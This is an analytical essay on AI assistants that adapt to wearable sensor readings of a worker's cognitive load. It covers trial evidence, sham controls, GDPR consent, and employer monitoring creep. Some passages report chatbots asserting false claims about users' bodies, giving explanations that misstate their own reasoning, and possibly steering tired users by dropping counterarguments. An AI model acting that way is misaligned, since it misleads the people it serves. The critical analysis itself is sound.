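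However, GuideAI also had a language model read the learner's handwritten notes every minute, so the tutor could correct misunderstandings. The comparison version gave no such corrections. A human tutor who read students' notes would also help them solve problems, without measuring their pupil size. The experiment shows that the whole system helped people learn, but it can't show how much the sensors contributed.

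The results for stress are weaker. Over four weeks, average scores on a 40-point stress questionnaire fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the MEM-STRESS group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the comparison group. After allowing for differences between individuals, the decline was about 2.3 points steeper with the ring, but the margin of error just included no difference. The MEM-STRESS group also started higher, so its scores had more room to fall back towards the average. Although the ring made conversations feel more personal, both groups rated the chatbot's recommendations about equally.

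EmotivChat's text version changed its encouragement in response to people's stress, but their stress was no steadier than with the fixed version and, if anything, varied slightly more.

None of the four trials measured errors in people's ordinary jobs. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* comes closer because it found a gain in accuracy on web-based tasks. The insurer would still need to count mistakes in claims.

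### Would false sensor data work as well?

People may like an adaptive assistant because they believe it understands them. A study can test for this with sham sensor data, which works like a placebo in a medical trial. Everyone wears the watch, but for some people the assistant responds to a recording from another day or another person, and changes its behavior just as often. If these people do as well as those whose live readings are used, the live readings added nothing, and any benefit came from shorter answers or from belief in the system.

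None of the four trials did this. In the MEM-STRESS study, the two groups even answered different flyers. One flyer invited people to try a smart ring, so the ring group probably attracted more people who like wearables. GuideAI's participants wore sensors in both conditions, but prompts to breathe slowly or sit up straight made it fairly obvious when the tutor was adapting.

EmotivChat came closest, because in both conditions people wore the headset and saw the same screens while the system calculated their EEG labels in the background. Wei acknowledges that participants may still have noticed the difference. A more serious problem is that only the adaptive image tool could edit the existing image description, which it did when excitement or interest rose. The comparison tool always used the same fixed routine. Participants praised the adaptive sessions for continuity and for remembering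 earlier wishes, as one would expect with a tool that edits instead of starting afresh. They might have been just as pleased with a tool that chose between the two routines at random.

A sham test would be easy to run on the handler's assistant. If the handlers agreed to take part, the builder could alternate weeks of live estimates with weeks of replayed ones, without telling the handlers or their managers which was which. The assistant should let urgent messages through in both kinds of week. If errors and ratings don't differ between the two over enough weeks, the insurer can keep the shorter answers and stop using the watches.

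### Ways in which an adaptive assistant can go wrong

A language model easily turns a guess into a fluent statement of fact. The MEM-STRESS chatbot told one participant that their body was "showing signs of stress and less recovery" and that this explained their fragile mood. The participant replied that travelling with a partner had used up their energy. The chatbot told another participant that they had slept badly, although they had slept well and the ring had given them a high score. Nearly half of the ring group reported problems with the sensor or tracking, such as runs recorded as swimming. A chatbot can also be wrong about a person while reporting its data faithfully. Two of the researchers read 15 conversations closely and found that the data supported every claim about the body.

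Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this. GazeMind reversed one eye measure at a time and, whenever the load estimate changed, checked whether the explanation gave that measure as the reason. GPT-4o with only the eye measures named the right one in 26 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the measure and task, while the full system did so in 86 to 97 per cent. An explanation that sounds sensible may therefore be wrong about what drove the estimate, and the user can't tell.

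Shimgekar and colleagues recommend presenting readings as questions and letting the person's own account override them. For the handler, "Would you like the short version?" is better than "You seem overloaded", because she can answer it without arguing about her state of mind. The question is also useful when the estimate is wrong.

Some people will believe the software over their own sense of how they are doing. In Wei's pilot studies, users tended to revise their view of their own emotions after seeing the headset's scores, so Wei hid the scores from everyone in the main experiments. Shukla and colleagues, who also kept the triggers hidden, found that telling people about their cognitive state sometimes made them more anxious. But the handler can't object to a judgement that is hidden from her. A reasonable compromise is to tell her beforehand what the assistant may change, and to let her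 look up the reason for any change afterwards.

One MEM-STRESS participant said the ring had helped them realise that their stress could be invisible to them. The study can't show whether this was a real discovery or a suggestion the participant accepted. Suggestion could also spoil a test of the load estimate. If the handler sees "high load" before she rates her own effort, her rating may move towards the label and make the software look more accurate than it is, so she should give her rating first.

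Steering people when they are tired is a more serious danger, although none of these trials tested it. Zhang's design responds to dropping attention with humour and unexpected questions, and to distraction with pulsing icons that draw the user's gaze. GuideAI becomes more energetic when a learner seems tired. These tactics may help a student finish a lesson, but they could also keep an exhausted handler working at half past five when she ought to stop. An assistant that shortens its answers under high load might also influence her decisions by leaving out the arguments against a settlement when she is least likely to ask for them, even if nobody intended this. The simplest protection is to let the estimate affect format and timing, but never the recommendation, the evidence for it or when the assistant asks her to approve a payment.

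An assistant may also simplify work that the handler wanted to do. She may enjoy a complicated flood claim, and a trainee has to struggle with some claims to become good at the job. High load alone doesn't show whether the effort is welcome. GuideAI partly allows for this by making material harder when load is low and engagement is high, but it still treats high load as something to reduce. Shukla and colleagues say they do not know whether people would come to depend on its help. A related problem may have appeared in the MEM-STRESS study, where people with the ring wrote less about their own stress than the comparison group. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's memory may have replaced some of the participants' own reflection, though the groups also differed in other ways.

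Finally, help can arrive at the wrong moment, and an alert that interrupts people because they are stressed may well add to their stress. In EmotivChat's brainstorming task, some people found the adaptive prompts puzzling or felt rushed by them, while others said the prompts gave them new ideas. Those who were puzzled asked to be told in advance what the assistant would do.

### Asking, or using what the computer already knows

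The handler can press a button labelled "short answers" to state her preference, whether she is overloaded, on the phone or already knows the policy by heart. The assistant doesn't need the reason to respond correctly. She can also choose a setting at the start of a claim, such as "explain everything" for an unfamiliar type of damage. However, someone who is struggling may forget the button. An occasional question between claims would help, provided it doesn't become another interruption.

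An assistant can time much of its messaging from task data. If the interruption models described by Pejović and colleagues are right, the best time to message the handler is usually after she closes one claim and before she opens the next. Software can detect that without estimating her load. Her calendar shows when she is in a meeting, and the phone system shows when she is on a call. In the SAP study, facts about the work explained far more of the variation in cognitive load ratings than the wristband data did.

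Shukla and colleagues suggest mouse movements, time spent on a page and speed of response as substitutes for body sensors. These signals are noisier, but they need no extra equipment and could supplement the task data. They are not automatically more private, since a detailed record of someone's mouse movements also shows how that person works.

Prompting on a fixed schedule is simpler still. Shimgekar and colleagues cite a four-week workplace study that compared stress-relief prompts triggered by sensors with prompts at set times. People completed more exercises when sensors chose the moment, but their stress did not fall significantly more. The study is evidence that sensing can improve the timing of prompts, but it does not show that better timing reduces stress.

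| Method | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Button or setting | Captures what she wants | She may forget it when she most needs it |
| Calendar, calls and open claim | Finds natural pauses | Cannot distinguish an easy claim from a hard one of the same type |
| Mouse and typing patterns | May reveal difficulty within a task | Noisy, and changes with the task and the equipment |
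| Fixed schedule | Predictable and easy to ignore | May interrupt at a bad moment |
| Body sensors | Might detect strain that she doesn't report | False alarms, and the burden of wearing them |

The insurer should start with the button and the task data, then use them as the baseline when it tests the watch. Comparing the watch with an assistant that sends every message immediately and always gives long answers would make it look better than it is.

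## Asking for consent when the data reveal more than load

Suppose the watch does better than the button and the task data in a trial, and the insurer wants to ask the claims handler to wear one. The insurer will probably mention shorter answers and fewer interruptions. But her pulse, skin and movement also respond to illness, pregnancy, alcohol and lack of sleep. The builder sees these as nuisances that spoil the load estimate, but they may matter more to her than anything else in the request, because other people could want to know about them.

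### What the same readings can reveal

A watch can register an infection before the wearer feels ill. In *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data*, Alavi, Bogu and colleagues (2022) monitored the heart rate and steps of 3,318 people, 84 of whom caught the coronavirus. Their software raised an alert for 67 of the 84 (80 per cent), either before symptoms appeared or in people who never developed any. When symptoms did follow, the first signals typically came three days earlier. Stress, alcohol and travel also set off alerts, though less often, so a similar system could wrongly flag the handler as ill.

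Watches can also detect atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. In *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (2019), Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues followed 419,297 Apple Watch users, of whom 2,161 received a warning of an irregular pulse. Of these, 450 later returned a usable ECG patch, and 34 per cent of the patches showed atrial fibrillation. The disorder comes and goes, so a patch that shows no atrial fibrillation does not prove the earlier warning wrong. When both devices were recording, the patch confirmed 84 per cent of the watch's warnings.

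Even RMSSD, the feature that the handler's software might compute anyway, can hint at such a disorder. Suppose five of her beat intervals are 620, 910, 540, 1,010 and 700 milliseconds. They average 756, which is an unremarkable 79 beats a minute, but

$$\text{RMSSD}=\sqrt{\frac{290^2+(-370)^2+470^2+(-310)^2}{4}}\approx 367\text{ ms}$$

compared with 28.7 in the earlier example. Missed beats can produce the same pattern, so this is no diagnosis. But a system that discards the raw signal and stores only RMSSD may still be storing a sign of heart trouble.

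There is less evidence on pregnancy. In *Feasibility of continuous distal body temperature for passive, early pregnancy detection*, Grant and Smarr (2022) analysed finger temperatures that 30 people had recorded with an Oura ring around the time they conceived. Night-time temperatures rose early enough that software could have raised an alert a median of nine days before the positive pregnancy test. Grant and Smarr calculated this retrospectively, and 30 people are too few to estimate reliably how many false alarms there would be in a whole workforce.

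Rings and watches estimate sleep directly. In *The Sleep of the Ring* (2019), de Zambotti, Rosas and colleagues compared an Oura ring with laboratory recordings of 41 young people. The ring recognised 96 per cent of their sleep but only 48 per cent of the time they lay awake. It would give a fair idea of when the handler went to bed, but would show less reliably how well she slept. Alcohol also affects overnight readings. Pietilä, Helander and colleagues studied 4,098 Finnish employees in *Acute Effect of Alcohol Intake on Cardiovascular Autonomic Regulation During the First Hours of Sleep* (2018). A measure of overnight recovery, based on HRV, fell by 9 percentage points after light drinking, 24 after moderate drinking and 39 after heavy drinking. These averages do not show how reliably one night's data could reveal that a particular person had been drinking.

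Finally, the readings can identify the person. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, trained a model on the movements of 55,541 people playing a virtual reality game. It identified the right person 94 per cent of the time from 100 seconds of new movement, and 73 per cent of the time from ten seconds. People at a desk move less distinctively than people in a fast game, so the figures would probably be lower in an office. Even so, a vendor that removes the handler's name from a headset recording may not have made it anonymous.

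The pregnancy, sleep and alcohol results all come from recordings made at night. If the handler wears the insurer's watch only at her desk, it won't record much of this information. Infection and an irregular heartbeat could still show up during the day.

### Evidence and fears

These studies show that the signals carry health information, but not that an employer could read it reliably. As with the overload alerts, most warnings would be false. If 5 of the insurer's 500 employees had an infection, software that flagged 80 per cent of them and 3 per cent of everyone else would flag 4 sick people and about 15 healthy ones. The healthy employees also have reason to object, because a false belief that someone is ill, pregnant or drinking can do as much harm as a true one.

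Many of the uses people fear remain hypothetical. Gelman (2026), in *Your Brain Clocks In*, a lawyer's essay on brain monitoring at work, retells a scenario by the legal scholar Nita Farahany in which a manager offers a 2 per cent raise while the employee's earbuds register that she is satisfied with it. Gelman also expects lawyers to use such recordings in disputes over injury compensation, for instance to argue that a worker's strain began before her shift. He describes both uses as foreseeable but reports no case of either. However, by Farahany's count, more than 5,000 companies already use EEG headwear from one Australian firm to check that workers are awake.

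Gelman also cites a finding by Colorado's legislature that neural data always contain information that can link them to the person they came from. This is a judgement by lawmakers, and data from a headband with a few electrodes may be much less identifying, but it is still a sensible assumption for anyone deciding what to store.

### Why stored readings are a bigger commitment

At 74 beats a minute, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, the handler's watch would record nearly 8 million beat intervals annually. Anyone who keeps them can analyse them later with newer software, perhaps after she has left the company. A model for detecting a rhythm disorder needs much the same input as a model for estimating load. So even if "we only measure cognitive load" is true of today's software, the stored intervals could be used to learn much more about her.

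A label such as "high" is safer because nobody can reconstruct heartbeats from it, but months of labels could still show that something in her life had changed. The personal baseline is harder to avoid. Estimating load requires knowing what is normal for her, and so does looking for infection or pregnancy. The builder can keep the baseline on her own phone and store only a running average instead of the readings behind it.

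### The conditions of valid consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must also be able to withdraw it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain how to apply these conditions. (The EDPB, the European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's national regulators.)

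To give informed consent, the handler must know at least who is responsible for the data, what data they collect, the purpose of each use and her right to withdraw. Where relevant, the insurer must also tell her about fully automated decisions and the risks of sending the data to countries with weaker protection. A notice could cover all of this and she might still not realise that the data can reveal a pregnancy, since few people who read "heart data" will think of that. The EDPB accepts that some cases call for more information, and this looks like one of them. She can give informed consent to a label that her phone deletes at the end of the day, but hardly to an open-ended archive of her heartbeats, because nobody can tell her about inferences that don't exist yet.

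Consent is specific if it covers a defined purpose. The EDPB says that "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. "Shortening answers and holding non-urgent messages when the estimate is high" would be much better. If the insurer later wanted to use the readings to plan staffing, it would normally have to ask again. The EDPB also requires a separate choice for each purpose, so the handler must be able to accept shorter answers without letting the vendor train its model on her readings.

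Whether the handler can consent freely depends on what happens if she refuses. In one of the EDPB's examples, a lifestyle app asks to use a phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need, and works only partly once the user withdraws permission, so the consent was never valid. In another, a shopper who withdraws permission to analyse her tastes goes back to receiving general discounts instead of personal ones, which the EDPB considers acceptable. So the handler may lose the automatic adjustment if she takes off the watch, but she must still have the assistant, and it must not become slower or less capable.

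Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The EDPB rejects letting people consent with one click but making them phone a call centre in office hours to withdraw. If the handler agrees in an app, she must be able to withdraw in the same app. Once she does, the insurer must stop collecting data and delete what it collected on the basis of her consent, unless another purpose with its own legal basis justifies keeping it. It can't quietly switch to a different legal basis after she withdraws.

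Model training makes withdrawal of consent harder to honour. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a legal commentary, argues that once data have been used in training, their influence can't be removed. Developers can retrain a model without one person's data, but few would do so each time somebody withdrew. The honest course is to tell the handler this before she agrees to training.

The last condition, that consent be unambiguous, rules out pre-ticked boxes and treating silence as a yes. A physical gesture can count if people know exactly what it means, but putting on the watch isn't enough, because people put on watches for many reasons. The GDPR also requires explicit consent where consent is what lifts its ban on using health data. The handler should therefore make an express statement, for example by answering yes to a clear question.

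### Whether an employee can freely agree

The insurer could meet most of these conditions with careful design, but ensuring that consent is freely given is harder. The EDPB considers it unlikely that employees can refuse an employer's request without fearing or risking bad consequences. It therefore says that consent "cannot and should not" be the legal basis for most data processing at work. It allows exceptions when employees face no adverse consequences, whether or not they consent. Its example is a film crew in an office, where people who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming.

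Handing over heart data for a year is a much bigger matter than moving to another desk for a day. *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017), from the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, is even stricter about wearables. The Working Party treated fitness tracker readings as health data, which employers may not process unless an exception applies, and thought it "highly unlikely" that employees could give valid explicit consent. Using an outside company that passes on only group averages would not make the monitoring lawful. The Working Party warned that even among more than a thousand employees, an employer could combine the averages with other information and single out people with, say, high blood pressure.

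The opinion does allow one arrangement, in which an employer gives its staff fitness trackers as a gift and only the employees can see the health data. The employer should check the maker's privacy policy before choosing a device. The Working Party was writing mainly about the law that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR kept both the ban on processing health data and the exception for explicit consent. The EDPB also relies on the opinion in its guidelines.

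An insurer that does not rely on consent might claim a legitimate interest in reducing mistakes. The Working Party says that such monitoring must then be necessary, proportionate and as unintrusive as possible. The insurer would find it hard to argue that the monitoring is necessary when a button can do much of the same job. Even if it succeeded, it would need a further exception for health data.

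### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Proposals to amend the GDPR have not yet changed this position. The European Commission published them in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had yet to agree its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. It had many amendments to consider, and *Ranking*, an analysis by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers over 1,000 of them. The changes were still proposals in mid-November 2026, when Turki (2026) wrote *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

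None of the changes that Wolters Kluwer's commentary discusses would alter the conditions for consent, but some could still affect the handler. The Commission proposed that information should no longer count as personal for a company that cannot identify the person it describes. A sensor maker that stored the handler's heartbeats under a code number might then have fallen entirely outside the GDPR. White reports that national governments rejected that change. Another proposal would let AI developers keep sensitive data in a training set if removing them took disproportionate effort, though they would have to prevent the data from influencing outputs or reaching others.

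Employers would keep their full duty to inform workers, because the proposal excludes employment from its simpler information rules. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* objects that the proposal adds no specific protection for workers. Turki reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the package would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU.

Gaudio and Nogarede's *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond* drew on experts in ten EU countries and found that workplace data rights are widely underenforced. The handler would be unwise to rely on a regulator noticing a breach, which is a good reason to prefer a design that never sends her readings to the insurer.

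### The case for letting her agree

Refusing to recognise any worker's consent also harms some workers. Adults may consent to surgery and to drug trials that could harm them. A handler whose migraines tend to follow overloaded afternoons may badly want a watch that quietens her assistant in time. Telling her that she is too dependent on her employer to make this choice overrides her considered preference. If she has a disability that makes it hard to notice strain, the refusal may deny her help with something her colleagues can do unaided.

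Dismissing consent doesn't always give workers more control, either. For many kinds of workplace data, an employer that can't rely on consent can rely on its legitimate interests instead. It then doesn't need employees' agreement, and they have only a right to object. Workers are arguably better off if they can refuse in advance.

Regulators accept that employees can sometimes give valid consent. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in *What if we carry out health monitoring?* that employers may consider consent if the choice is real and refusing carries no risk of negative consequences. It gives a voluntary wellbeing programme as an example. *Litigation Chamber rules on validity of employee consent under GDPR*, a note by the law firm AKD, describes a decision in which a data protection authority accepted that an employee had consented freely despite the imbalance of power. That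 case also involved specially protected data. So the dispute is mostly about how rare valid consent is and how much an employer must do to prove it.

The argument from dependence is weakest when the employer isn't involved. If the handler buys her own watch and pairs it with her own assistant, nobody has asked her to wear it, so she can't lose her job for refusing. She chooses the device, sees the readings and can stop wearing it whenever she likes. She still has to trust the sensor maker and the model provider, but she is in the same position as anyone else who buys a smartwatch.

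Her job makes this harder because she can't paste claimants' medical reports into a private assistant, so the one that drafts her letters has to be the insurer's. A workable compromise is for her phone to estimate her cognitive load and switch the office assistant to "short answers", a setting she can also choose by hand, so that the insurer receives her preference but no heart data. This arrangement differs enough from an employer's scheme to be treated differently, as long as the insurer doesn't start asking who uses it.

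### What pushes people towards yes

Even a small payment changes what people agree to. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) offered University of Illinois employees randomly assigned rewards for completing a health screening. Without a reward, 47 per cent completed it, compared with 59 per cent of those offered $100. Raising the reward to $200 added only about four percentage points. So about a fifth of those who took part for $100 would not have done so without it.

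That doesn't prove that they were coerced. Some may have been indifferent and pleased to have the money. The EDPB does not ban incentives, though the employer has to show that consent was still free. But $100 means more to a trainee than to a manager, and a bonus for wearing the watch in effect penalizes those who refuse. The insurer should pay nothing for consent. If it wants to compensate people for their time in a trial, it should pay the same to those who use only the button.

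Defaults may be more powerful than money. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82 per cent did. With no default, the figure was 79 per cent. The question was hypothetical, and most people probably approve of organ donation more than of heart monitoring. But the large gap suggests that a high sign-up rate for a watch that comes switched on would be weak evidence of what employees want. The Working Party states clearly that leaving a default setting unchanged is not consent.

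Pressure from colleagues is harder to measure and prevent. If seven people in a team of eight wear the watch, the eighth may have to explain why she doesn't. A keen team leader who mentions how much the watch has helped can apply pressure without meaning to. A chest strap is hidden under a shirt, but everyone in the room can see who isn't wearing an EEG headband. Consent to headgear deserves more suspicion than consent to a watch, because people choose less freely when their choice is visible all day.

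### What workers say they would accept

Few studies have asked office workers directly about giving body data to an AI assistant. In *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?*, Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues wrote that too little was known about how everyday workers see wellbeing sensors. Surveys on monitoring in general find plenty of resistance. In *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), the Pew Research Center reported that 61 per cent of US adults opposed using AI to track workers' movements, and 56 per cent opposed using it to record when office workers are at their desks. People might be more willing if the data served them and stayed with them, but Pew's questions can't show whether they would be.

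For *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), Chowdhary, Kawakami and colleagues presented a hypothetical sensing technology to six focus groups with 15 participants in all. A sample that small can reveal concerns but not how many workers share them. They concluded that workers are vulnerable to "meaningless consent", which undermines both workers' autonomy and the value of the data. This should concern builders too, because someone who feels forced to wear a watch may wear it loosely or leave it in a drawer.

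The participants wanted changes to the technology and the policies around it, so a clearer consent form would not have satisfied them. Chowdhary and colleagues judged consent by a standard from feminist scholarship, under which it should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. The GDPR does not require enthusiasm. A handler who shrugs and ticks the box may have legally consented, but under this standard her shrug should prompt the insurer to find out what bothers her.

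Developers can find out which uses workers would accept by involving them before the design is finished. EnduRAI's *Listening to Workers* (2026) describes a project that is developing a muscle-sensing wristband for factories, with workshops at two industrial partners starting in December 2026. Workers are to help set the rules for using their data and be able to switch off individual sensing functions. They may also decide that the band is worth wearing only for certain tasks. These are plans, and the project has yet to show that workers' objections change the product. Still, a claims handler might well accept a watch for complicated flood claims and refuse it for the rest of the day, and an employer who asked only a single yes-or-no question would not learn this.

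### A procedure for asking

Before asking anyone, the insurer should decide what it will do if many people refuse. If the project can't go ahead without nearly everyone, refusal isn't a real option, and the insurer should change the project. Everyone should keep the button and the task-based timing, so people who refuse the watch still have a decent alternative.

The notice should be short and put the uncomfortable facts near the top. Using the error rate from the earlier example, it might read:

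> Your watch measures your pulse, your movement and the conductance of your skin. Your phone uses these readings to estimate when you are overloaded. About two in three of its alerts are wrong. The same readings can show signs of illness, an irregular heartbeat, pregnancy, alcohol or poor sleep. Your phone deletes the readings after 24 hours and keeps only the averages it uses as your normal baseline. The company receives only your setting for short or normal answers. If you say no, or stop later, you keep the same assistant.

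The text should then name the organisation responsible and link to the full details. The EDPB suggests testing such a text on a panel of readers. The insurer could ask a few handlers to explain in their own words what the readings might reveal and who can see them, then rewrite any passages they misunderstood.

Each use needs its own question, with neither answer selected in advance:

| Question | What leaves her phone | If she says no |
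|---|---|---|
| May the watch switch your assistant to short answers? | The setting | She switches it by hand |
| May it also hold non-urgent messages? | The setting | Messages arrive between claims, as they do for people without a watch |
| May the vendor train its model on your readings? | Heart and skin readings, which might identify her | Nothing changes |
| May an independent tester check how well the estimate works for people like you? | Error counts and any details she volunteers | Nothing changes |

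To keep managers from learning who refused, someone outside the management line should run the sign-up, such as an external provider that the works council has approved. Neither consent nor refusal should be recorded in a personnel file. The insurer can offer everyone the same watch as a gift, whether or not they connect it to the assistant, so that whether someone wears one doesn't reveal their choice. Short answers from the assistant don't reveal it either, because everyone can select them by hand.

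Take-up figures can reveal individual answers. If a manager learns that seven of her eight handlers have signed up, she needs only a little gossip to identify the eighth. If she learns that all eight have signed up, or none, she knows everyone's answer. The provider should report one figure for the whole company, and none if the company is small. People should be able to refuse by ignoring the invitation, without giving a reason or receiving a reminder.

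A worker should be able to stop data collection with one tap on the screen where she agreed to it. A separate option should let her pause it for a doctor's appointment or a day when she doesn't want to wear the sensor. The phone should show her what it has deleted and, if she let the vendor use her readings, which uses the vendor can't undo.

The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent, but the EDPB recommends renewing it at appropriate intervals. A month after the start is a good time for the insurer to ask a claims handler again, because by then she will know what wearing the watch is like. After that, twice a year seems reasonable, and if she doesn't answer, the sensing should switch off. The insurer must ask again sooner if the purpose changes, and should do so if the data go to a new company or a software update lets the watch infer something new, such as pregnancy. It shouldn't go back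 to people who said no until the scheme changes in a way that might matter to them, since repeated asking is also pressure. The request should never come from the handler's line manager or in the weeks before her appraisal, and the assistant shouldn't make it in the middle of a difficult claim.

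## Preventing an aid to the worker from becoming monitoring by the employer

A claims handler might agree to let her AI assistant use readings from her watch to decide when to shorten its answers. A couple of years later, her manager could have a chart of the whole team's cognitive load, even though every decision along the way seemed reasonable at the time. Function creep, the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, tends to happen this way. Once the readings exist, a new use takes little extra work, and there is usually a plausible reason for it.

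### How a private estimate could end up in an injury claim

At first the estimate stays on the handler's phone. Then the vendor offers the insurer a dashboard of team averages to help it judge whether the assistant is worth the price. The dashboard shows that load peaks on Mondays, so the manager brings in an extra person, which everyone welcomes. At appraisal time, he remembers which handler's scores raised the average. When she later falls ill and blames overwork, the insurer's lawyers ask for the readings.

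Any load score could count against a worker in that appraisal. A manager could read a high score as a failure to cope and a low score as a sign of too little work. But a claims handler might also score high because she is the best at the hardest claims and so is given them.

One product already covers the first three steps, from private estimate to staffing. *Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health*, a case study from EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, describes an EEG headband that estimates fatigue in miners and drivers. It doesn't name the product, but the description fits SmartCap, made by an Australian firm. The driver sees her fatigue level on a display in the cab and can take a break. If she stays at level 4 for two minutes, her employer gets an alarm. Supervisors also see live data on a dashboard, managers can use the trends to plan shifts, and a map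 combines fatigue results with each vehicle's position. The maker designed the headband to do all this, so it isn't strictly function creep, but turning the private warning into a staffing tool takes very little technical work.

The trams in Croydon, south London, are a better example of uses accumulating over time. In November 2016 a derailment there killed seven people and injured 62, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee. Inside Croydon's *drivers warned of fatigue risks two years before tram crash* (2017) reported that the operator's parent company wanted to try a device that shines infrared light into drivers' faces, and that the drivers' union, ASLEF, held a strike ballot over it. In October 2017, the network fitted its trams with Guardian, a camera system that detects closing eyes and inattention. It sounds an alarm and then vibrates the driver's seat.

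Stewart (2019), writing for Britain's rail regulator, reports that in April 2018 the operator began using Guardian data to identify individual drivers who needed more support, under a procedure it had agreed with the unions. By January 2019 it was consulting on new rosters that took the data into account and ended seven-day runs of work. Stewart (2020) adds that alerts reached the company almost immediately, through a data centre in Arizona, and that the operator counted repeat events for each driver and managed them through its "performance procedures". According to Seeing Machines (2026), which makes the system, the data have also helped uncover sleep apnoea, diabetes and overactive thyroids in a number of drivers.

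Much of this looks like a benefit. A driver with untreated sleep apnoea is better off knowing about it, and few people would want the seven-day runs back. But the company installed the camera to wake drivers up, and its data is now used for rosters, individual follow-up and medical findings.

The clearest documented case of individual appraisal involves handheld package scanners rather than body sensors. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026) cites documents that Amazon workers filed with the US labour relations board. The scanners tracked packages but also recorded the minutes each worker spent "off task". According to the workers, 30 such minutes in a day could bring a written warning, and 120 could mean dismissal. Some said they were afraid to go to the toilet. An employer could treat minutes of low cognitive load in the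 same way, though this is not a documented practice.

Recordings could also still be used in an injury claim. Gelman expects lawyers to demand them from the vendor, which holds the raw signal, while the worker typically has no contract with the vendor and no access to her own file. An employer might present a low alertness score just before a fall as a sign of intoxication or carelessness, although nobody has validated the vendor's threshold for that purpose. But the recordings could also help workers who claim that their work made them ill. Such claims are usually hard to prove, and a time-stamped record of strain would be much stronger evidence than most of these workers have now.

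### The case for letting the employer know

Driver fatigue kills people, which is a serious argument for telling employers when their drivers are tired. *What's next in driver fatigue technology*, an article in the trucking publication CCJ, gives an official count of 644 deaths in drowsy-driving crashes in the US in 2024. It also cites an estimate that 17.6 per cent of fatal crashes between 2017 and 2021 involved a drowsy driver, which implies a far higher toll. Talebi, Rogers and Drews (2026), who study haul-truck operators in mines, cite experiments in which 17 to 19 hours without sleep impaired people about as much as a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 per cent, the legal limit for driving in much of Europe.

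A warning that only the driver receives has a weakness: it relies on someone who is half asleep and may lose money by stopping. An employer who also receives the warning can tell her to pull over, send a replacement and make sure she doesn't lose money.

An Australian freight company first ran eyelid cameras silently, then let them warn drivers, and later sent the alerts to its dispatchers as well. Fatigue events fell by 66 per cent with the in-cab warning alone and by 94 per cent with both. The extra fall suggests that alerting dispatchers matters. It is large enough to take seriously even though the camera's maker funded the analysis, the company may have changed other things over the same years, and the figures count closed eyes rather than crashes.

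*Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector* (Higginson, Dawson and Sprajcer, 2019) describes interviews by consultants with close to 80 drivers, managers and other staff at 12 freight and bus companies. Almost all believed that the devices would greatly reduce fatigue and distraction at the wheel, but the companies had volunteered and were already using the technology, so the sample probably included few sceptics. Most drivers preferred devices that raise an alert when something unsafe happens to ones that monitor them continuously. Participants also wanted drivers to have an incontestable legal authority to stop driving, which seems a fair return for letting the company see the alerts.

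There is also a medical argument for preventing monitoring by the employer. EU-OSHA reports that between 4 and 7 per cent of a workforce account for 75 per cent of the headband's risk events. If 100 workers had 100 alarms in a month, five might have 15 each, while the other 95 shared the remaining 25. Some of those five may have a sleep disorder that a doctor could treat. They are also the workers a careless employer would most want to dismiss, and the industry already uses the phrase "get tired and get fired" for this fear.

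An employer with a good reason to check whether workers are tired may still not need to record their brain activity. Nordqvist (2026), in *Workplace wearables*, summarises advice from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety, to use the least intrusive means that achieves the objective. Talebi and colleagues tried one possible method, a short reaction test on a smartwatch, with 46 operators at three mines. Reactions slowed by about 30 milliseconds between two and five in the morning, when people are normally least alert. That is an average over a great many tests, and it doesn't establish that a single test can identify a tired operator. Testing also misses whatever happens between tests. But it comes close to measuring whether an operator can respond in time, and it reveals much less about the rest of her life than a brain recording would.

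### Whether accidents have fallen

There is little direct evidence that fewer eye closures lead to fewer accidents, although the link is plausible. Mendes, Terradillos and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Technologies in Occupational Safety and Health*, reviewed 60 studies of devices ranging from motion sensors and smart helmets to exoskeletons. They found good evidence that wearables can detect risks, but only limited evidence of any sustained fall in accidents. Most of the studies were short or took place under controlled conditions. Because the review covered far more than fatigue and left out industry reports, where a company's accident figures are most likely to appear, it does not settle whether a particular fatigue device works. A vendor who promises fewer accidents should still have to provide figures that support the claim.

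The published evidence on the EEG headband has the same gap. EU-OSHA reports that fatigue incidents fell to almost zero after an Australian mine made the headband compulsory for the operators of 83 haul trucks in 2012, but it gives no figures for accidents. *SmartCap Validation* (2015) reports that researchers at the University of Chile, using data from the supplier, found that the headband's signals matched clinical EEG and followed the expected daily rhythm. This supports the accuracy of the measurement but does not show that the headband prevents accidents.

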